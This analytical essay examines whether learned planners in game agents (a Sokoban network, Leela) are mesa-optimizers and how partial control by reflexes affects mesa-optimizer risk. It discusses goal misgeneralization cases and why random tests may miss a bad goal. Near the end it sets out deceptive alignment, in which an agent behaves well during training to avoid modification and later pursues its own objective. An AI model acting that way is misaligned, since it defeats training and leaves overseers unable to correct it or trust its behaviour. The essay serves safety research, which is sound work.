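Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes, and every door in training is red. An agent whose internal objective is to reach red things would earn as much in training as one whose objective is to reach doors. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent that seeks red things would walk past the doors.

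Hubinger and colleagues also write the relationship between the objectives as a pair of equations:

θ\* = argmax over θ of E[*O*_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[*O*_mesa(π | θ)].

Here θ is the network's parameters and π_θ is its policy, the rule that assigns an action to each situation. In the first equation, training picks the parameters whose policy does best on the base objective. In the second, that policy is the one that does best on the mesa-objective. The second equation expresses full control, which the paper assumes. Elsewhere, the paper more carefully links coherent, goal-directed behavior to the *degree* to which the mesa-objective selects the outputs, and a footnote says it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

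If a planner and reflexes divide the states between them, a different equation describes the policy:

π_θ(*s*) = the planner's move if *s* is in *C*, and the reflex's move otherwise,

where *C* is the set of states in which the planner decides. The mesa-objective then explains the moves in *C* and no others. If planner and reflexes feed one shared plan, as they may in the Sokoban network, even the moves that follow the plan may partly reflect something other than the mesa-objective.

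The paper's own model of why mesa-optimizers arise already implies a mixture. Let *P* be the total amount of optimization that training can perform, and *N* the number of different situations that each need their own policy. The network can perform an amount *x* of optimization on whatever situation it is in, but training must spend *f*(*x*) to build that ability. The rest of *P* goes into tuned responses, spread over all *N* situations. Training then favors the value

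*x*\* = argmax over *x* of (*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

With the invented values *P* = 10,000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*², the best *x* is *N*/2.

| Situations (*N*) | Optimization by internal search | Optimization from tuned responses | Share from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 495 | 2% |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 40% |
| 150 | 75 | 29 | 72% |

More varied tasks increase the share of search, but tuned responses still contribute in every row. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its shares don't translate into shares of moves. Still, the model predicts a network that relies partly on search and partly on reflexes, so full control by search is a strong assumption even on the paper's own terms.

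### Whether the Sokoban agent is a mesa-optimizer

In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Taufeeque and colleagues claim that their Sokoban network establishes that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They mention an earlier claim that transformers perform a kind of linear regression internally, but don't count this as agentic behavior. They consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, internally optimize a goal.

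Taufeeque and colleagues' evidence is that the network has a planning process and a learned value function that differs from the training reward, because the strength of a route in the path channels ignores the cost of each step. They describe the difference as benign.

This is an example of an internal criterion that differs from the reward yet leads to similar behavior in training. But the difference is small, because the network usually picks the shorter route in ordinary play. Even in the test where it kept a route of 13 squares instead of one of 7, the six extra steps would lose only 0.6 points, while a 30-move solution earns 11. The network still delivers boxes to targets, so this resembles an imperfect approximation of the training objective more than a different goal, such as reaching red things instead of doors.

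The network may contain information about the length of its plan. Taufeeque and colleagues think it estimates future reward by counting the active squares in the path channels. This estimate is a separate output that is used in training but doesn't determine the moves. So what the network "values" depends partly on which output one examines.

Whether the agent fits the 2019 definition is less certain. The definition requires a search, and the same group tentatively concluded in 2024 that the network doesn't perform one. The definition also requires an explicit objective. The network represents the targets and grows routes from them, but researchers haven't found a single place where it scores outcomes. They could test how explicit the objective is by editing the target-marking channels to mark an ordinary floor square. If the network then planned a route to that square and delivered a box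 there, its planner would be using the marked squares as a goal that can be changed.

The goal is also very narrow. Before the Sokoban work, a FAR AI researcher studied a network that finds paths through mazes. He considered it technically a learned optimizer because it could connect any two points, but he thought its range of goals was too limited for it to be very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. Sokoban requires harder planning, but the range of goals isn't much wider.

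Hubinger and colleagues apply the term "mesa-optimizer" to a whole network that implements an optimization process, not to a component inside it. A network could therefore qualify even if reflexes produced most of its moves, so we can accept the label without knowing how much the planner controls.

### A planner that decides few moves could still do great harm

A planner that controls only 4% of moves could still do serious damage if it had a bad goal, because those moves may be the irreversible ones. In Sokoban, a single bad push can lose the level even if the other 29 moves are sensible.

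We have some reason to expect a planner to have the most influence where mistakes do the most damage. Training strengthens the planner when its moves earn more reward than the reflexes' moves, and this happens most clearly where the natural-looking move leads to failure, as in the corridor levels. However, the published experiments don't show whether the Sokoban planner generally has more influence in critical states than in easy ones.

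In larger systems, the concern is actions that nobody can undo. The essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* treats "generalization without room for mistakes" as the most fundamental problem, which is roughly how to ensure that AIs reject catastrophically dangerous actions when people can't learn from a first failure. A planning circuit's low average influence would provide little reassurance, because a single such action could cause a catastrophe.

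The argument that a planner poses less risk if it decides few moves is stronger when the harm requires a long series of unusual actions. Suppose the harm takes three moves that only the planner would choose, and the planner has an independent 4% chance of deciding each one. The chance that it decides all three is 0.04³, or less than 1 in 15,000. But the decisions may not be independent. If the same features of a situation activate the planner each time, it could decide all three moves almost as often as it decides one. It also doesn't need to control the routine steps in between if reflexes would carry them out anyway. For example, a Sokoban agent has to walk to a box whether the next push is good or bad, so reflexes could handle the walk.

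### Reflexes might restrain a planner with a bad goal

A planner with a bad goal would be less dangerous if reflexes blocked its worst moves. Leela's last layers show how this could work, often suppressing a sacrifice that look-ahead supports in favor of a safer move. A similar preference for cautious, familiar actions might stop a more capable system from carrying out a dangerous plan.

Reflexes that hold a planner back could fail to do so in unfamiliar situations. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training has to prepare heuristics in advance for every situation the network may meet, whereas a search can find an action for the situation at hand. A planner might therefore keep working where the reflexes no longer respond correctly.

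Results from the game networks don't clearly support this worry. The Sokoban network can plan on boards larger than any in training, but its routes fade when they get too long, so the planner also has limits. Researchers haven't measured whether its reflexes fail sooner. In Leela, reflexes may well keep overriding plans in unfamiliar positions. Leela computes the solutions to some puzzles that probably never came up in its training, but its last layers override them.

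However, in those puzzles the last layers suppressed winning moves. Those layers seem to respond to whether a move looks risky, which has little to do with whether the plan's goal is good. A harmful plan made up of quiet moves might not be suppressed. Suppressing a move also doesn't change the planner's goal. When the Sokoban network runs into an obstacle, it suppresses the blocked route and often finds another to the same target. If a reflex suppressed one harmful route, a planner of this kind might also find another.

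Training doesn't necessarily remove a bad goal that reflexes restrain. If the planner's goal leads to low reward in some states, training can correct the goal or strengthen a reflex that overrules the plan. Either change increases reward, but strengthening the reflex leaves the bad goal in place. The result would resemble what Hubinger and colleagues call suboptimality alignment, in which a system with the wrong objective behaves well because of a limitation. Their example is a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans diligently as long as its model of the world wrongly implies that cleaning destroys dirt, and stops when the model improves. Reflexes that restrain a planner could likewise stop working after further training or a change of environment.

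### Tests on ordinary states mostly sample reflexes

Developers might try to find a bad goal by testing a network before they use it. If the planner chooses the agent's action in a share *q* of states, the chance that *n* randomly chosen test states include none of those states is (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Share of states the planner decides | Chance that 50 tests include none | Tests needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
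|---|---|---|
| 4% | 13% | 74 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

Even testing a state where the planner determines the move may not reveal a wrong goal, because a wrong goal often leads to the same action as the right one. If the planner determines the move in 4% of states, and its goal leads to a visibly different move in one-tenth of those, only 0.4% of states would reveal the problem. Fifty random tests would include none of these states 82% of the time, and developers would need 748 tests for a 95% chance of including at least one.

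Partial control also affects how well training corrects the planner's goal. The learning rule adjusts parameters according to their effect on the network's outputs, so it does little to correct the goal in states where the plan doesn't affect the move. A long training run partly makes up for this. In 2 billion steps, a planner that decides the move in 0.1% of states would still decide about 2 million moves. But if the right and wrong goals never conflict in training, more steps of the same kind won't distinguish between them.

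Developers can choose which states to test instead of sampling them at random. In Sokoban, a program could list a level's critical states, and researchers could test the agent there. They could also build levels in which two possible goals require different pushes. This would greatly reduce the number of tests, provided that researchers know which states are critical and have some idea of what the wrong goal might be. But for a system that acts in the real world, nobody can make a complete list of critical states.

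Inspecting the planner might help more. Jenner's best guess about Leela is that look-ahead always runs to some extent, even when reflexes alone would find the move. If so, researchers could read a plan in ordinary states and learn something about the planner's goal, without waiting for a state in which the planner decides the move. A planner that rarely controls behavior would then be easier to detect by looking inside the network than by watching how the agent behaves.

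Researchers usually train a probe to predict the moves an agent later makes. If the plan seldom decides those moves, they are poor labels for the plan, and the probe may learn to read the reflexes instead. In the puzzles where Leela abandons its plan, researchers avoided this problem because they knew the winning line and could look for it. If the agent's goal were unknown, they would first have to guess what the plan might contain.

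### Reflexes can pursue a wrong goal without a planner

A network without a controlling planner is not necessarily safe. In the forum post *Malign generalization without internal search*, Barnett describes an agent that identifies which of several cases it is in and performs the actions stored for that case. His example is a lunar lander trained with landing pads that are always red. It learns to fire its thrusters according to whether the red ground is to the left, to the right or directly below. If it later encounters a red crater and a blue landing pad, it steers skillfully toward the crater, even though no part of it compares possible flights.

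Barnett argues that such agents could become very capable, because some of their stored responses could be complicated programs, including search programs. Such an agent closely resembles a network in which a planner handles some states and reflexes handle the rest. The outer rule determines when the planner runs and what problem it works on, so the agent can go wrong even if every search works correctly.

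A commenter in the discussion, who appears to be Hubinger, describes this as optimization with an objective that depends on the case, which fits the mesa-optimizer framework. The commenter adds that an agent probably needs optimization to have capabilities robust enough for serious risk, but is quite uncertain about this. Barnett objects that if an objective contains enough special cases, calling the agent an optimizer explains nothing that a list of its rules wouldn't. Barnett also worries that inspection methods that look for one objective would fail on such an agent. The commenter expects fixed rules to be easy to read, and is more concerned about an objective that changes along with the agent's own optimization.

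Researchers have since found many trained agents that competently pursue the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a game in which a character crosses a level full of obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When they made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases, even though its value estimate, a prediction of future reward, was highest just in front of the wall. As in the Sokoban network, the value estimate and the moves reflected different criteria.

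In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

Langosco and colleagues state that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization and that their work doesn't demonstrate it. They measure goal-directedness by testing whether an agent's path through the environment fits the pursuit of some reward better than it fits a fixed policy with no goal. In a grid world, a policy that reliably went to the wrong square had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed by this measure, while one that had memorized a single route and got lost elsewhere had about 7%. The measure uses only the path, so a planner and a set of reflexes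 that produced the same path would receive the same score.

The CoinRun agent may not be purely reflexive, even though it is a feedforward network with no memory. The Sokoban ResNet has no memory either, and a probe can still read future moves from it. Langosco and colleagues did not test whether their agents plan, so their results show that wrong goals occur in trained agents, but not whether planning or reflexes produced them.

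*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the failure without requiring that a network represent a goal. The network must be able to do the intended task in the new setting, but its behavior must fit a different goal. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. Asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" It behaved as if it had to ask at least one question before answering.

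Their study also includes a case of irreversible harm. An agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. As it got better at chopping, it usually destroyed the whole forest, and it took a long time to learn to chop sustainably. The agent still cut down every tree in versions where none could grow back once all were gone. Shah and colleagues didn't look for a planner, and a reflex to chop any nearby tree could explain the early behavior.

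More varied training can help whether or not the network plans. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a more systematic remedy, which is to train the agent to minimize regret, the difference between the best possible reward on a level and what the agent earns. If a wrong goal loses the agent 10 points in one level out of 1,000 and nothing elsewhere, average reward falls by only 0.01 points, but the regret on that level is 10. The paper proves that wrong goals can survive when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the worst-case expected regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than random variation of the levels, although they didn't always find the policy the theory requires. They can't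 help with situations outside the designers' range of levels.

Reflexes alone can therefore produce a wrong goal, but it is less clear that they can produce a catastrophe. Most of these failures happen in environments close to the training environment, where the learned skills still work. A system that could overcome new obstacles while pursuing a wrong goal would be more dangerous. Hubinger's doubt that reflexes could do this remains plausible, and the results from game agents neither confirm nor refute it.

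### How much control each step requires

Partial control weakens some steps of the 2019 argument much more than others.

| Claim | Control the planner needs after training |
|---|---|
| Training can produce an internal optimizer | None |
| The optimizer's objective can differ from the training objective | None |
| The objective determines the network's behavior in general | Full, or nearly full |
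| The planner steers the network toward a wrong objective over many moves | Sustained control, except where reflexes would make the same moves |
| The planner causes serious harm with one or a few irreversible moves | Control in those critical states |
| The network competently pursues a wrong goal by reflex | None |

The first two claims require the planner to have had some influence during training, since a planner that never affected a move could not have increased reward and probably wouldn't have developed. But its influence could later shrink without its objective changing. The last row, which isn't part of the original argument, describes another way a similar danger could arise.

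Predicting a network's behavior from its mesa-objective requires its planner to have full control. If the planner shares control with reflexes, the argument for mesa-optimizer risk no longer supports the claim that the network consistently pursues one hidden goal. It still supports the narrower warning that a network may behave well in nearly every state but make a harmful choice in the few where its planner decides.

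This matters for *deceptive alignment*, the most worrying possibility that Hubinger and colleagues discuss. A deceptively aligned system behaves well in training to avoid modification, then pursues its own objective afterward. In their toy example, programmers train an agent to go to corner A of a grid, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and training can modify it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times.

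Partial control could make such deception easier to sustain. If reflexes already took the agent to A, the planner wouldn't have to imitate good behavior in every training episode. It would need control only when the agent could safely turn to B. But deceptive alignment also requires an objective that extends beyond the next parameter update, some model of the objective that training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. Nothing suggests that the Sokoban agent or Leela meets these conditions, so we can't use them to estimate how likely deception is in a system that does.

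### From small game agents to larger systems

Jenner thinks the evidence of look-ahead in Leela is scientifically interesting but only mildly useful for AI safety. He doubts that a vague, high-level understanding of a network would help much by itself. Safety arguments about learned search tend to concern a general search process with a compact objective that could be swapped for a different one, and he thinks it quite unlikely that Leela contains such a process. Leela might search using many chess-specific rules of thumb and never explicitly represent the goal of winning.

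Taufeeque and colleagues, who study a network that plays Sokoban, say in their conference slides that they want to be able to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. When they first released their network, they argued that most work on mesa-optimizers had been conceptual, partly because researchers lacked a clear example to study. They hope eventually to detect mesa-optimizers automatically and change their goals. A small network helps because researchers can check a claim about its goal against its weights and its behavior. In the slides, the group also suggests using it as a test case for automated interpretability.

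The Sokoban work shows that training without a built-in planner can produce a planning process that researchers can locate, edit and partly explain. Similar mechanisms appeared in four more networks, so this wasn't an accident of one training run. The methods for separating planner from reflexes may carry over to other networks. But Taufeeque and colleagues had to inspect the network's 96 channels by eye, and they could label only 75 of them. Even GPT-2 small, an old language model they use for comparison in their slides, has about 100 times as many parameters as the Sokoban network. Larger networks may also store plans in forms that are much harder to read than directions marked on the squares of a board.

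The share of moves that a planner decides is unlikely to carry over to other systems. It depends on the task, the architecture and the training levels, and it could rise or fall as systems grow. A larger network has room for more reflexes and for a better planner. More varied tasks should favor search, if the toy model from 2019 is right. Jenner's caution therefore seems justified for any numerical conclusion about larger systems. The Sokoban group's case depends on whether its methods can find a goal that nobody knew beforehand.

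Researchers could test those methods on a Sokoban network with a more serious flaw by training copies of the DRC on levels whose targets always lie along the right-hand wall, then moving the targets elsewhere. Some copies might keep pushing boxes to the right, as the CoinRun agent kept running right. A second team, without knowing how the training and test levels differed, would try to identify the goal from the path channels. If routes grew from the empty squares along the right-hand wall, the planner would have the wrong goal. If routes grew from the real targets but the boxes still went to the right, the planner would have the correct goal and reflexes would be overriding it.
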